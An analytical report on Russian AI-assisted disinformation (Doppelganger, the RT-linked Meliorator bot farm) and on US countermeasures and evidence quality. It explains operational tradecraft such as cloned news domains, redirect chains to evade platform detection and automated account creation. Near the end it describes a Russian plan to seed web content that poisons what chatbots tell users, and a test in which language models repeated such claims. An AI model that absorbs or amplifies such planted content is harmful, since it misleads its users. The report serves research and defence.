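# Julian E. Barnes's reporting on Russia's AI-assisted disinformation and the US response

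## What Barnes reported, and on what evidence

Julian E. Barnes covers the US intelligence agencies for The New York Times. Since 2018 he has written, alone and with colleagues, about Russian influence operations, which are attempts by a state or its agents to sway opinion abroad while hiding who is behind them. Some of the later articles concern operations that used generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The two most important are Doppelganger, which has been active since 2022 and publishes false stories on copies of real news sites, and a bot farm that US authorities linked to the Russian state broadcaster RT in July 2024. A bot farm is a set of fake social media accounts run largely by software from one place.

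Barnes covered security for The Wall Street Journal from Brussels and Washington before joining The New York Times' Washington bureau, according to his Times staff biography, *Julian E. Barnes*. The people who know most about intelligence matters are usually not allowed to speak on the record, so it matters whether each of his articles relied on an official's word, a court document or a private researcher's data.

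Barnes's mix of sources changed over the years. In October 2018 he relied on unnamed officials. *Russian Intelligence Agencies Push Disinformation on Pandemic*, which he wrote with David E. Sanger, used declassified intelligence accusing the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, of pushing English-language propaganda through a government information centre called InfoRos. In 2023 he again relied on American officials for an article on Asharq Al-Awsat's *Julian E. Barnes* page about Vladimir Putin's plans to wear down Western support for Ukraine. In March 2024 Barnes and Sanger drew on a private firm, Alethea, as well as on officials.

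West Hawaii Today's *US and allies target Russian bots working to spread propaganda* (2024) is a reprint, without a byline, of the bot farm article by Steven Lee Myers and Barnes. It relies on affidavits from that summer, which are sworn statements that investigators give a court when they ask for a search or a seizure. Indictments followed in September, and Barnes, Glenn Thrush and Myers covered them in *U.S. Announces Plan to Counter Russian Influence Ahead of 2024 Election*. Small Wars Journal's *Trump Dismantles Government Fight Against Foreign Influence Operations* (2025) summarizes the 2025 article, which covered the government's own offices.

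| Date | Article | Authors | Subject | Main kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2018 | Report on Cyber Command's election operation | Barnes | Messages to individual Russian operatives | Unnamed officials |
| July 2020 | *Russian Intelligence Agencies Push Disinformation on Pandemic* | Barnes and Sanger | Websites linked to the GRU | Declassified intelligence |
| October 2023 | *Putin's Next Target: US Support for Ukraine, Officials Say* | Barnes | Propaganda against aid to Ukraine | American officials |
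| 27 March 2024 | *Russia Amps Up Online Campaign Against Ukraine Before U.S. Elections* | Barnes and Sanger | Doppelganger and better-hidden operations | Officials, intelligence assessments, private researchers |
| 9 July 2024 | *U.S. and Allies Take Aim at Covert Russian Information Campaign* | Myers and Barnes | The bot farm | Affidavits, plus an anonymous briefing |
| 4 September 2024 | *U.S. Announces Plan to Counter Russian Influence Ahead of 2024 Election* | Barnes, Thrush and Myers | Sanctions, indictments, domain seizures | Official announcements and court papers |
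| 20 February 2025 | *Trump Dismantles Government Fight Against Foreign Influence Operations* | Myers, Barnes and Sheera Frenkel | Cuts to the offices that tracked foreign influence | Agency decisions, officials' statements, outside experts |

Myers and Barnes also reported, on 21 August 2024, on a federal investigation of Americans who had worked with Russian state television.

### The steps of an influence operation

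An operation of this sort is mostly clerical work. Its operators have to invent people, each with a name, a face, a home town and an email address to register the account. They have to write posts in the idiom of a country they may never have visited, and publish them at plausible hours from accounts that don't all look alike. Other accounts then repost, like and reply, partly to make the message look popular and partly to push it into conversations that real users are reading. Finally, the operators watch the response, which can shape the next batch of posts. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Russian operatives ran targeted advertising and then used networks of bots to monitor Americans' reactions and see which messages did best.

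Generative AI helps with some of these steps far more than others. Inventing people and writing in their names used to take staff who knew the language, but a model does both in seconds. It can also sort thousands of replies by mood. In the text carried by West Hawaii Today, Myers and Barnes wrote that a campaign could now take minutes to create, whereas the same work before the 2016 election had required "an army of office workers". They did not attribute this comparison to a named official, and it concerns only labour. Hybrid CoE's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026), a paper from the European centre in Helsinki that studies hybrid threats, similarly lists lower cost among the benefits of AI tools, which networks linked to Russia and China have used since at least 2022, mainly to boost existing tactics.

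A timer and a script are enough for posting and amplifying. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) documents how Doppelganger turned to the US midterm elections in October 2026. More than 50 fake personas on X each posted once, in bursts timed to the second. Over 1,000 other accounts then quote-posted that material in reply threads under politicians, news outlets and sports accounts. Each of these amplifiers posted about once every 14 minutes, a pace any person could keep up, but together they produced about 80 quote-posts a minute. The quote-posts contained no added text, so no person or machine had to write anything for them.

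### Output, reach and effect

Alethea estimated the total at 150,000 quote-posts or more, and found that no single post in the campaign drew much authentic engagement. The number of posts measures an operation's output and the number of people who see them measures its reach, but neither measures its effect on what people think or do.

Suppose a firm employs ten writers, who publish 200 posts a week against military aid to Ukraine. Twenty real people read each post, which makes 4,000 readings a week, 40 of them by undecided people. The firm then buys access to a language model and publishes 20,000 posts a week. But the new accounts have no followers, and the platform deletes many of them within hours, so the posts now average half a reader each, for a total of 10,000 readings a week.

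Output has grown a hundredfold, while reach has grown two and a half times. If the extra 6,000 readings all come from people who already opposed the aid, the firm still gets 40 readings a week from the undecided, and there is no reason to expect the effect to change. The effect could even shrink if seeing so many posts teaches readers to recognise the accounts. Conversely, a single fabricated story may reach millions if a famous politician repeats it.

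In one real case of the lopsided kind, OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts originating in Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The operators had built a website of copied and misattributed academic work, and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. The operation appears to have reached relatively small audiences. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt, of the Council on Foreign Relations, agreed about the reach but considered the infrastructure itself a sign of progress. The site had listed some of the Council's experts without their consent.

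Lisa Kaplan, Alethea's founder, told the Times in October 2026 that hostile governments would not keep running these campaigns if they did not consider them effective, according to a Ukrainian summary of the article, InternetUA's *Росія активізує операції з впливу на американських виборців напередодні проміжних виборів* (2026). Her argument is evidence of what governments believe, and a contractor that depends on government money has reason to encourage that belief whether or not any voter has been swayed. Commentary on the 2024 bot farm also failed to separate the operation from its effect. Russia had used AI to lie "better, faster, and more believably", according to *A Russian Bot Farm Used AI to Lie to Americans. What Now?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. "Faster" is easy to support because it describes output, but "more believably" needs evidence from readers.

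### The tools Washington has used

The US government has six main tools against such operations, including public disclosure, domain seizure and sanctions. Public disclosure names the operation and its operators so that platforms, editors and voters can discount the material. Domain seizure lets the government take over internet addresses under a court order, which disables whatever depends on them, such as a cloned news site or the email accounts behind a batch of fake users. Sanctions freeze assets. The Treasury imposed them in March 2024 on the Moscow company behind Doppelganger and on the company's founder, according to the legal publication Lawfare, and that September it froze the assets of ten more people and two organisations.

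The US government can indict individuals, although suspects who stay in Russia are unlikely to see an American courtroom. It can also work with platforms to remove accounts. X voluntarily suspended fake users in July 2024, in what the Justice Department presented as a joint effort of federal, international and private partners. The State Department can add visa restrictions and cash rewards for information. It announced both in September 2024, according to ABC7's *Biden administration targets Russia over 2024 election disinformation efforts*.

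Operators can replace much of what these measures remove. The three cloned news sites in Alethea's 2026 case date from May 2025, eight months after the FBI seized nearly three dozen domains.

Cyber operations are the least visible tool in the US response. In October 2018, before generative AI, Barnes reported on one that was under way two weeks ahead of the midterm elections. Cyber Command, the US military's cyberwarfare branch, was sending direct messages to individual Russian operatives to tell them that Americans had identified them and were tracking their work. Barnes called it the first known overseas cyberoperation to protect American elections. Officials said the targets were oligarch-funded hacking groups and intelligence operatives who took part in disinformation. Some had worked on the 2016 campaign.

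Senior defence officials insisted that they were not directly threatening anyone. Former officials pointed out that they hardly needed to, because the United States had already indicted and sanctioned other Russian operatives, and anyone it singled out could guess what might follow. Officials limited the operation largely to keep Moscow from escalating, for instance by taking down the power grid. A former official told Barnes that in 2016 Cyber Command and the National Security Agency had hesitated to offer the White House options because Russia might learn too much about American espionage techniques.

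Some American officials believed the first operations had at least partly blunted the Russian effort, but Barnes wrote that their effectiveness was hard to assess so early. Twitter and Facebook had also been purging Russian accounts, and Ben Nimmo, then a disinformation researcher at the Atlantic Council, credited those purges with weakening the propaganda. British officials had seen less activity than they expected after Britain and the Netherlands publicly exposed Russian agents. The operations, the purges and the exposures could each explain a quieter autumn, and nobody gave Barnes figures that would separate their effects.

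### What an anonymous briefing can establish

Defence officials would not tell Barnes how many people they were targeting or how they were sending the messages. The Moscow Times (2018) noted that Reuters could not immediately confirm the story and that the Pentagon did not immediately reply to a request for comment. A reader that week could be fairly confident that officials had described such an operation to an experienced reporter, but could not learn its size, method or results.

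The officials may also have had another reason to talk, because publication served their policy. The operation works by telling Russian operatives that they have lost their anonymity, and it works better if other operatives read about it in The New York Times. That doesn't make the account false, but officials in that position have little reason to volunteer failures.

Fair Observer's opinion column *Is NYT the Little Journal that Could?* (2023) puts the complaint more harshly. It dismisses Barnes's work as "hearsay reporting" and objects to the habit of recording what officials "believed". Its main example is Havana Syndrome, the unexplained illnesses among American diplomats and spies. The column is partly right. "Officials believe Russia did it" can be accurate even if Russia wasn't involved, and careless readers take it as a claim that Russia did it. But the wording lets readers distinguish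 what officials believe from what happened, and the column's charge of "fake news" would need evidence that the officials didn't hold that belief.

Court papers are stronger evidence than anonymous briefings because an investigator swears to an affidavit, and the document lists domains and accounts that outsiders can look up. Myers and Barnes used both kinds of evidence in their July 2024 article. They had affidavits about the bot farm, but their report that Russia's wider election strategy was unchanged from 2016 and 2020 came from a briefing by intelligence officials who would not be named. Even an affidavit is one side's account, though, and with arrests unlikely, a defence lawyer may never test it.

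In September 2026 the Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that classified assessments had found the Kremlin authorising another online campaign, and that officials had no evidence of attempts on voting equipment (NV, *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms*, 2026). A month later Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the House and Senate intelligence committees, described a classified assessment in much the same terms (Matishak, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*, 2026). Their account is good evidence that the newspaper correctly reported what the agencies think, but weaker evidence that the agencies are right, since officials and lawmakers were probably drawing on the same secret intelligence, and both lawmakers belong to the party they named as Russia's target.

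Private researchers collect their own data, so their findings can count as separate evidence. InternetUA reported that when the Times asked American officials in October 2026 about the network Alethea had found, the officials did not know of that particular campaign, although the intelligence agencies had noticed Doppelganger becoming more active.

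## Doppelganger and the Social Design Agency

In late March 2024, Barnes and Sanger reported that Russia was working harder online to cut off Western military aid to Ukraine and was hiding its role better than before. Besides Doppelganger's cloned news sites, they described Russian operators amplifying statements by real Americans, such as a member of Congress's argument that money for Ukraine should pay for patrols on the southern border. The amplification made these opinions look more widely shared than they were. The First Amendment protects much of this speech, so the government can't simply have it removed.

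American and European officials said Putin had put a growing number of these operations under Sergei Kiriyenko, the first deputy chief of staff in Putin's Presidential Administration. The GRU ran others, and Doppelganger often promoted websites with past links to that agency.

The article's main claims have nothing to do with AI. The "harder-to-trace technologies" that Barnes and Sanger described conceal where a message comes from, though the phrase might make a reader think of language models.

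They also called the new methods far more skilful than those of 2016, when Russia invented Americans on Facebook and Twitter and posted in their names. Court papers released in September 2024 suggest that they overstated the difference. Doppelganger's cloned news sites were more elaborate than anything from 2016, but the operation still relied mainly on invented Americans to get people to read them.

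### How a cloned article found its readers

The fullest public account of the network is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), sworn by an FBI counterintelligence agent in Philadelphia. It describes how three Russian organisations divided the work. The Social Design Agency (SDA), a public relations firm specialising in election campaigns, and Structura, a technology company next door, made the cloned sites. Ilya Gambashidze founded both firms, and Nikolai Tupikin ran Structura. ANO Dialog, under Vladimir Tabak, invented its own news brands. The same articles appeared on the cloned sites and under the invented brands, which the agent took as a sign that the organisations were working together.

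To clone a newspaper's website, the operators leased a web address that matched the real one except for the ending, such as .pm in place of .com for The Washington Post. They copied the paper's layout and logo, and put a real reporter's name and photograph above an article the reporter had never written. One article urged the Biden administration to "just make a peace agreement and move on". A suspicious reader who clicked the menus or other links would land on real Washington Post pages. Some copies also reproduced the original site's cookie notice, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Actors Supporting Kremlin-Directed Malign Influence Efforts* (2024).

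Anyone who typed the bare address of a clone saw a blank page or an error message. The article opened only from its full link, and search engines generally didn't list it. This helped hide the clones, but it meant the operators had to bring in every reader themselves. Fake profiles posted the links in comments on social media, and the network bought advertisements. *The Russian influence operations targeting the 2024 US elections* (2024), by the Atlantic Council's digital forensics team, DFRLab, describes the network's throwaway Facebook accounts, which each launched a single advertisement. Some links sent readers through a string of seemingly random websites before the false article appeared, which makes the destination harder for a platform to spot and block.

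Four invented customers had leased many of the addresses. The FBI traced their cryptocurrency payments to a cluster of wallets funded by a man with Russian identity papers. He told American investigators in March 2024 that he only exchanged money for strangers and didn't know where it came from. The FBI also found that the customers mostly logged in during Moscow business hours and that one of them hid behind at least three layers of rented servers.

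The evidence against Kiriyenko comes mainly from Gambashidze's notes, which cover at least 20 meetings at the Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. In them, Gambashidze refers to the senior figure as "SVK". The agent infers that this is Sergei Vladilenovich Kiriyenko, and the initials, the setting and the others' deference to him make the inference a strong one. In April 2022 SVK told the group that effective propaganda needed a "nuclear psychosis" and exaggeration. By July he was calling something, probably the campaign, "an impossible task". A note from the following January contains the complaint that "they are expecting fake news from us every day".

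### What the operators used AI for

The security company Recorded Future judged in *Obfuscation and AI Content in the Russian Influence Network “Doppelgänger”* that Doppelganger had probably used generative AI to write news articles. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that Doppelganger's operators had used its tools to translate text and to write posts and comments, according to an NPR story carried by WYSU (2024). OpenAI's finding is firmer, because a company can see what its own customers ask for, while an outside researcher has to judge from the finished text.

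Records the FBI obtained from Meta under a warrant indicated that Facebook advertisements attacking American politicians used AI-made images and videos. Some came from pages with names like "CNN California" and "California BBC". DFRLab's *Doppelganger* reports that researchers also found an AI-generated picture of Biden losing a race to Trump on the fake Washington Post site.

Leasing addresses, copying pages, hiding servers and buying advertisements took ordinary web skills and money. The writing wasn't fully automatic either. SDA had at least 27 translation invoices, worth thousands of dollars. One, from December 2023, lists six files whose names match headlines on the fake Washington Post and Fox News sites. Whoever sent the invoices may have used software, but SDA was still paying someone else for work that a language model could do almost for free. Lisa Kaplan of Alethea told SC Media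 that the use of generative AI had so far been limited.

Officials described the use of AI more strongly in the press release than in the affidavit it accompanied. In the release, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government-Sponsored Foreign Malign Influence Operation*, the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, spoke of "reliance on cutting-edge AI to sow disinformation". The affidavit's introduction mentions advertisements "in some cases" created with AI tools, and a later paragraph refers to "apparent use". The stronger wording spread further, and *DOJ vs. Doppelganger*, from the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, repeated "cutting-edge AI" among its main lessons from the case.

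### How sanctions made the seizure possible

On 20 March 2024, a week before the Barnes and Sanger article, the U.S. Department of the Treasury imposed sanctions on SDA, Structura, Gambashidze and Tupikin, accusing them of running more than 60 sites that impersonated news organisations. An asset freeze might have little effect on a Moscow firm with few American assets, but the sanctions also barred Americans from doing business with it. That ban mattered more because the network leased many of its web addresses through American companies.

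The FBI argued that leasing a web address for SDA or Kiriyenko without a licence violated the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which makes it a crime to wilfully cause an American company to serve a person under sanctions. It added that sending money into the United States to promote such a crime is money laundering, even if the money was legally obtained, and that the government can seize property involved in money laundering. For the clones, it cited trafficking in counterfeit goods or services as a second ground, because the pages carried registered trademarks such as The Washington Post's logo.

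Neither ground depends on whether an article was false or whether a person or a machine wrote it. This avoids the free speech problem that Barnes and Sanger had raised, but the case can't reach operators who only repost real Americans' words from foreign servers. The sanctions argument also helps explain why so many pages of the affidavit are about Kiriyenko. Some of the leases dated from 2022, before Washington sanctioned SDA, but Kiriyenko had been under sanctions since March 2021, so those leases were also illegal if he was in charge.

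Investigators also sought evidence of intent. On the day of the March sanctions, FBI agents visited a relative of Gambashidze who is an American citizen. The relative later confirmed that Gambashidze knew about the sanctions and passed on his reply: "what they say about me is not completely true".

On 4 September 2024 the Justice Department announced that it was seizing 32 web addresses, and Barnes, Thrush and Myers covered the seizure that day. The number can mislead, because many of the cloned sites were already gone. One of the invented customers had leased 30 lookalike addresses from the registrar GoDaddy, and only nine were still active. Another had leased 30 addresses in 2022, and SDA seemed to control only one of them. Long before the seizure, registrars had been taking down some of the old addresses and the operators had been letting others lapse.

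### Plans for American voters

The U.S. Department of Justice affidavit includes SDA's own planning papers. In autumn 2023 the firm began work on "The Good Old U.S.A. Project", which aimed to persuade Americans that their country should fix its problems at home instead of "wasting money" in Ukraine. The plan had separate messages for voters in six swing states and described its material as "bogus stories disguised as newsworthy events". As people reacted to targeted advertisements, a "psychological response group" would join the comments, and bots would steer the busiest discussions.

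Attorney General Merrick Garland said that one planning document listed securing Russia's preferred result in the election as a goal. The Justice Department replaced the names of the American parties in the public versions with labels such as "U.S. Political Party A", as The Record's *DOJ seizes dozens of domains used in Russian influence campaigns* noted. Microsoft's *MTAC Election Report 4* described Doppelganger and two other Russian groups turning against Kamala Harris's campaign at about the same time. It took the timing as a sign of orders from above, and said Microsoft had seen Russian operators turn on the Democratic candidate late in three consecutive presidential elections.

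Another proposal, "The Guerrilla Media Campaign in the United States", covered eight divisive topics and called for many "perishable" accounts, which SDA evidently expected platforms to delete. It advised "a minimum of fake news and a maximum of realistic information". A third plan called for 200 Twitter accounts, four for each state, half of them dormant. Together they were to gain a million followers within a year. If only the 100 active accounts gained followers, each fictitious local activist would have needed an average of 10,000, more than most real local activists have.

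SDA also planned to reach Americans through other countries. One project would stir up anti-American feeling in Mexico, and another would address Israelis and, through them, Jewish voters in the United States.

These papers are good evidence of SDA's plans but weaker evidence of its actions, because most of them are proposals from a contractor that wanted work. The Meta records confirm that the network bought advertisements, and the surviving web pages confirm the clones and the invented brands. The million subscribers appear only as a target.

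### Did it work?

Thomas Rid, a scholar of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, made the best-known case that Doppelganger mostly didn't work. In *The Lies Russia Tells Itself*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2024, he used SDA's leaked internal files to argue that the firm had exaggerated its success to its clients in the Kremlin. SDA treated exposure as an achievement, because it could present an alarmed report from a Western newspaper or a platform as proof that the enemy was worried. Rid concluded that anxious Western coverage had helped the operation more than its own posts had.

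Other SDA files fit this account. In one document in the affidavit, SDA lists 15 publications about the campaign, by Meta, Le Monde and others, and boasts that Western countries are "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project". Lyndell (2026), in *Putin's "Doppelgängers"*, reported for the Russian investigative outlet The Insider that a later hack turned up a folder of such cuttings, compiled for the Presidential Administration. SDA had an incentive to present press coverage as evidence of success, because its clients in Moscow had little way of checking its effect on audiences in Ohio or Bavaria. SDA did keep dashboards of public opinion abroad, but these couldn't show whether support for Ukraine had fallen because of the campaign or because of something else, such as inflation or bad news from the front.

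In NPR's 2024 reporting, researchers similarly said that many known operations had not reached large audiences of real people and that AI had not made them more convincing (*This is what Russian propaganda looks like in 2024*, Michigan Public, 2024). Lyndell, who had the hacked correspondence, judged that the team had had "more failures than successes".

Still, a firm that oversells its work can have some successes. Andy Carvin of DFRLab compared the method to making cheap goods in the hope that one becomes the toy of the season. If each attempt costs almost nothing, the average result is a poor guide to the method's potential, because it would likely be low even just before a hit.

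Russian disinformation may have had an effect in late 2023. A Russian newspaper and a fake American news site published a false story that Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, had bought a yacht. Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene reposted it, and JD Vance, then a senator, asked on a podcast whether Americans should lose benefits so that one of Zelensky's ministers could buy a bigger yacht. The story had reached people who would vote on aid to Ukraine, which could not have been learned by counting clicks on cloned websites.

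Lyndell attributes the yacht story to Doppelganger, partly because SDA filed the reposts in its folder of cuttings. But if Rid is right, SDA would have filed them no matter who made up the story. The fake American site belonged to John Mark Dougan, a former US Marine living in Russia, so SDA may have been taking credit for someone else's work in the best example of success. Vance and Greene opposed the aid anyway, so the story may have given them a talking point without changing any vote.

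DFRLab found that PrideWave, an Instagram account attached to a fake LGBTQ+ site, had posted memes with more than 500,000 views and thousands of likes. Nobody has shown what viewers thought of the memes or whether they went on to read the site's articles, which attacked Biden and Ukraine.

Some of SDA's work also took place on the street. Its folder included reports on the Stars of David that appeared on buildings in Paris in late 2023. According to VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet, leaked files also connect the firm to a provocation for which a Serbian court convicted three men. Graffiti can frighten residents even if nobody opens a cloned newspaper. Rid's argument is persuasive about the cloned sites, the comment campaigns and what SDA told its clients, but it is much less reassuring about the street operations.

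### After the seizure

SDA's network operated continuously from 2022 into 2026, according to *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026), by the internet research firm DomainTools. In May 2026, DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) described largely the same system as before, with fake news sites supplying material to Telegram channels and clusters of bots on X. The network's posts about the October midterm campaign, which Alethea documented, came more than two years after the first American sanctions.

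Most of what outsiders know about the firm's later work comes from leaks. Delfi Estonia, a news outlet, obtained files from a messaging platform that both Kremlin and SDA staff used, and shared them with other newsrooms. *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax*, from the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, uses the files to tie the firm to a false story about a Zelensky apartment in Dubai. The files also offer a clue about who made the yacht story. According to *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, by the analyst gnidaproject, they point to contact between the Presidential Administration and Storm-1516, a separate Russian group known for planting fabricated stories, and perhaps to some coordination with the GRU. If so, these groups are less separate than their names suggest, which fits the mixture of Kremlin aides and GRU websites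 that Barnes and Sanger described in 2024.

The campaign also kept looking for real people to spread its messages. One of the meeting notes in the affidavit reads "We need influencers!" and adds "we are ready to wine and dine them". Cristo (2026) reported in *Revealed* that hacked data from Recent Reliable News, Doppelganger's main invented brand, show that the site approached hundreds of Russia-friendly Western commentators. In Israel, operatives used fake media and fabricated experts and were still at work just before the October 2026 election, according to Lyndell and Aronov (2026) in *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman*. SDA had proposed an Israeli campaign in the papers the FBI seized.

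Lyndell describes designers using AI to make deepfakes and strategists using it to find the most sensitive issues in each country. The second use is new compared with the 2024 evidence, because it helps decide what to say as well as produce the content cheaply. It may not add much, though, since a strategist hardly needs AI to identify migration as a divisive issue in Germany.

In a larger change, SDA now wants to influence AI systems themselves. Bloomberg's reporters examined 73 leaked files from between May 2023 and April 2026 and found a plan called Project 2026 for a network of Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and sham think tanks. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) reports that the sites were meant to shape what search engines and chatbots tell people about politics. This reverses the method of the cloned newspapers,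 which search engines generally didn't list. The German part alone called for about 200,000 web pages, but the results so far are modest. According to InternetUA, SDA built at least three of the Wikipedia-style sites, and the hosting company blocked them.

The idea is plausible. In October 2026 the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates the reliability of news sites, published *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, a test of two language models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven in ten of its 128 relevant answers. GDI chose subjects that mainstream outlets barely cover, where a model that searches the web finds little else to draw on, so the figure doesn't measure how the models answer ordinary questions about well-reported news. The test also didn't single out sites made by SDA.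 But a propagandist can choose obscure subjects too, and a reader who gets the claim from a chatbot never sees the site's strange web address.

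## The bot farm tied to RT

On 9 July 2024, two months before seizing Doppelganger's web addresses, the Justice Department disclosed a separate Russian operation on X, formerly Twitter. Its 968 fake accounts, many posing as Americans, promoted the Kremlin's view of the war in Ukraine. Myers and Barnes reported the case in the Times that day. In the version West Hawaii Today carried, they treated the case as confirming earlier warnings that AI would make dubious content easier to produce and spread.

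RT had been losing its usual ways of reaching foreigners. The European Union banned Russian state media after the 2022 invasion, and TikTok, Facebook and Google limited access to it, according to WAMC's NPR report *U.S. says Russian bot farm used AI to impersonate Americans*. The channel RT America closed in March 2022 after DirecTV and Dish dropped it, according to CyberScoop's *US, international authorities seize Russian AI bot farm*. According to the court papers, a deputy editor-in-chief at RT proposed a bot farm as another way to distribute its material. RT's leadership agreed, and a developer began buying infrastructure in April 2022.

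In early 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's main security service, formed a "private intelligence organization" whose members included the editor and other RT employees. The Justice Department said the Kremlin had approved and funded it. Security Boulevard's *DOJ Shutters Massive Russian Bot Farm Spreading Disinformation* (2024) quotes an FBI agent who wrote that the organization's true purpose was "to advance the mission of the FSB and the Russian government".

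### What the FBI could trace

The public evidence is stronger for RT's part than for the FSB's. Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They've Unraveled A Russian Bot Network* reports that the investigation began with a tip from a US government agency that the affidavit doesn't name. The tip covered the RT employees, the FSB officer and the Kremlin's approval. The FBI then tried to corroborate it.

X gave the FBI the email addresses behind the suspect accounts, many of which used one of two unfamiliar domains, mlrtr.com and otanmail.com. VOA's *Russia falsely denies ties with AI-operated disinformation bot farm on X* reports that mlrtr.com supposedly belonged to a Lithuanian resident called Milan Blokhin. "Blokhin" had used a Lithuanian VPN to hide his location, but had opened his email from Moscow without it. His Google account listed a second email address for password recovery, which in turn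 listed a third. The third dated from December 2015 and had a phone number belonging to one of the RT employees in the tip.

Anyone with the same records could retrace those steps. Press accounts of the affidavit describe no comparable trail to the FSB officer or the Kremlin, so readers have to trust the unnamed agency about those links. The agency may have excellent evidence that it can't publish. It also determined that the officer's organisation had started providing "investigative services" to RT. Talking Points Memo interpreted this as a cover that hid the FSB's role from RT itself.

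The identity of the editor is less certain than some coverage suggested. The Justice Department identified the editor only as "Individual A". Myers and Barnes noted that RT's website listed Anna Belkina as deputy editor-in-chief, and Defense One's *US, allies take down Kremlin-backed AI bot farm* (2024) implied that the department had placed Belkina in the FSB officer's organisation. But the affidavit apparently describes the person behind the idea as head of RT's "Directorate of Digital Journalism", whereas Belkina's listed duties were communications, marketing and strategic development. A broadcaster can have several deputy editors, so the shared title is weak evidence that Belkina is Individual A.

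RT's press office responded to the allegations with a joke: "Farming is a beloved pastime for millions of Russians." Belkina said in a statement published by Defense One that the farm was a dacha with tomatoes and strawberries, "sadly without any help from the FSB". The state news agency RIA Novosti complained that such Western accusations never come with evidence, a claim that the registration records contradict.

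RT's editor-in-chief, Margarita Simonyan, had been more open on Russian television that February, when she described creating information sources with no visible link to RT and replacing them whenever someone shut them down. A later Justice Department indictment of RT employees quotes her on "an entire empire of covert projects". She wasn't talking about this bot farm specifically, and she had reason to boast to a Russian audience, but her remarks make it hard to read the farming joke as a denial.

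### How the software made Ricardo Abbott

The fullest technical account is the FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), an advisory written with the US military's Cyber National Mission Force and Canadian and Dutch agencies. Meliorator's operators worked in a control panel called Brigadir, which had one tab for "souls", the fake identities, and another for "thoughts", the actions those identities would perform. A second program, Taras, ran in the background and carried out the instructions.

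One of the fake identities was Ricardo Abbott, supposedly from Minneapolis, whose X account was created in June 2023. No public log shows how the identity was created, but the advisory makes the likely steps fairly clear.

To create the Abbott persona, an operator would have started by choosing an archetype, a template that set traits such as location and politics. The software filled in whatever the operator left blank, including biographical details. The operator then needed an email address for Abbott, because X asks for one at registration. The developer controlled two domains and could create as many addresses on them as they liked. According to VOA, 922 of the 968 accounts used mlrtr.com and the other 46 used otanmail.com, so Abbott's address was probably at mlrtr.com.

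X sends a code to a new user's email address to check that somebody reads the mail there. In this case the email arrived on the developer's server, where a script automatically copied the code and returned it to X. Meliorator also gave each persona a proxy, an intermediate computer in the country where the persona was supposed to live, so Abbott would have appeared to be connecting from the United States.

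To look normal, the bots followed real accounts that matched the interests in their profiles. Most of the accounts they followed had more than 100,000 followers, and the rest included well-known politicians and other bots. An operator could use the "thoughts" tab to make one persona or a group of them post, like, repost or comment.

In autumn 2023 Abbott posted a video of Putin saying that parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania were gifts from the Russian forces that had liberated them from the Nazis. The video was captioned in block capitals, describing Poland as "Stalin's gift to the Poles". Other bots could then make the post look popular. Some had almost empty profiles and mainly liked posts, while more elaborate ones built up followers and repeated disinformation from both bots and real users. The published documents don't show which accounts, if any, boosted Abbott's video.

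The other published examples are similar. A bot named "Sue Williamson", of Gresham, posted a video claiming that fewer foreigners were fighting for Ukraine than public estimates suggested. Nine days later it posted a clip of Putin talking about the "New World Order". Another bot posed as a constituent of a candidate for federal office and answered the candidate's posts about Ukraine with a video of Putin justifying the invasion.

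### Which steps used generative AI

Most of this is ordinary automation. Long before language models existed, programmers were writing the kinds of scripts needed to create email addresses, copy a confirmation code, choose a proxy and like a post on command. In the advisory, these scripts get the bots past X's checks, although CSIS wrote that Russia had proved AI could "trick platforms into believing personas are not bots at all".

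The FBI and its partners said that AI had generated the profile photos, but the tool they named for this is Faker, a free library that programmers use to fill test databases with invented names and addresses. Faker mostly picks from lists and templates, which isn't generative AI. Perhaps Faker fetched the photos from another source, or perhaps the agencies were using the term "AI" loosely.

The software's ability to formulate messages, including their topic and framing, to suit a bot's archetype is a better candidate for generative AI, since language models do this well. But the advisory only lists this as a capability and gives no example of a post that a model wrote, and neither the advisory nor the press release names a model. The four posts described in the release are all videos, and three show Putin speaking, so there was little for a model to write beyond a caption. Wray, the FBI's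 director, said that Russia "intended to use this bot farm to disseminate AI-generated foreign disinformation". Russia may have intended this, but the published posts don't show it happening.

Two other details suggest that AI played a modest role. Meliorator could answer direct messages but generally did not, because the bots would have had to respond in real time. An operator with a good language model connected to the system would have had less reason to avoid this, since language models are best known for chatting in real time. And the bots that FBI analysts and their partners considered the most legitimate-looking were personas with "no AI-ties". Meliorator built those from data that a web crawler had collected, some of it associated with a website called Nemezida.

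### Minutes against an army of office workers

Myers and Barnes wrote that with AI, a campaign can be ready in minutes, while the same work in 2016 needed an army of office workers. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) puts the team behind the 2016 operation, at a Russian company called the Internet Research Agency, at 400 people, who posted across 470 pages, accounts and groups. Meliorator's operators had about twice as many accounts and presumably far fewer staff, although none of the published documents gives a staff number.

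This bot farm took much longer than "minutes" to set up. The developer started buying infrastructure in April 2022, and the posts in the release date from about a year and a half later. Once the software worked, an operator could probably have produced a new batch of personas in minutes, but someone had to build and maintain the software.

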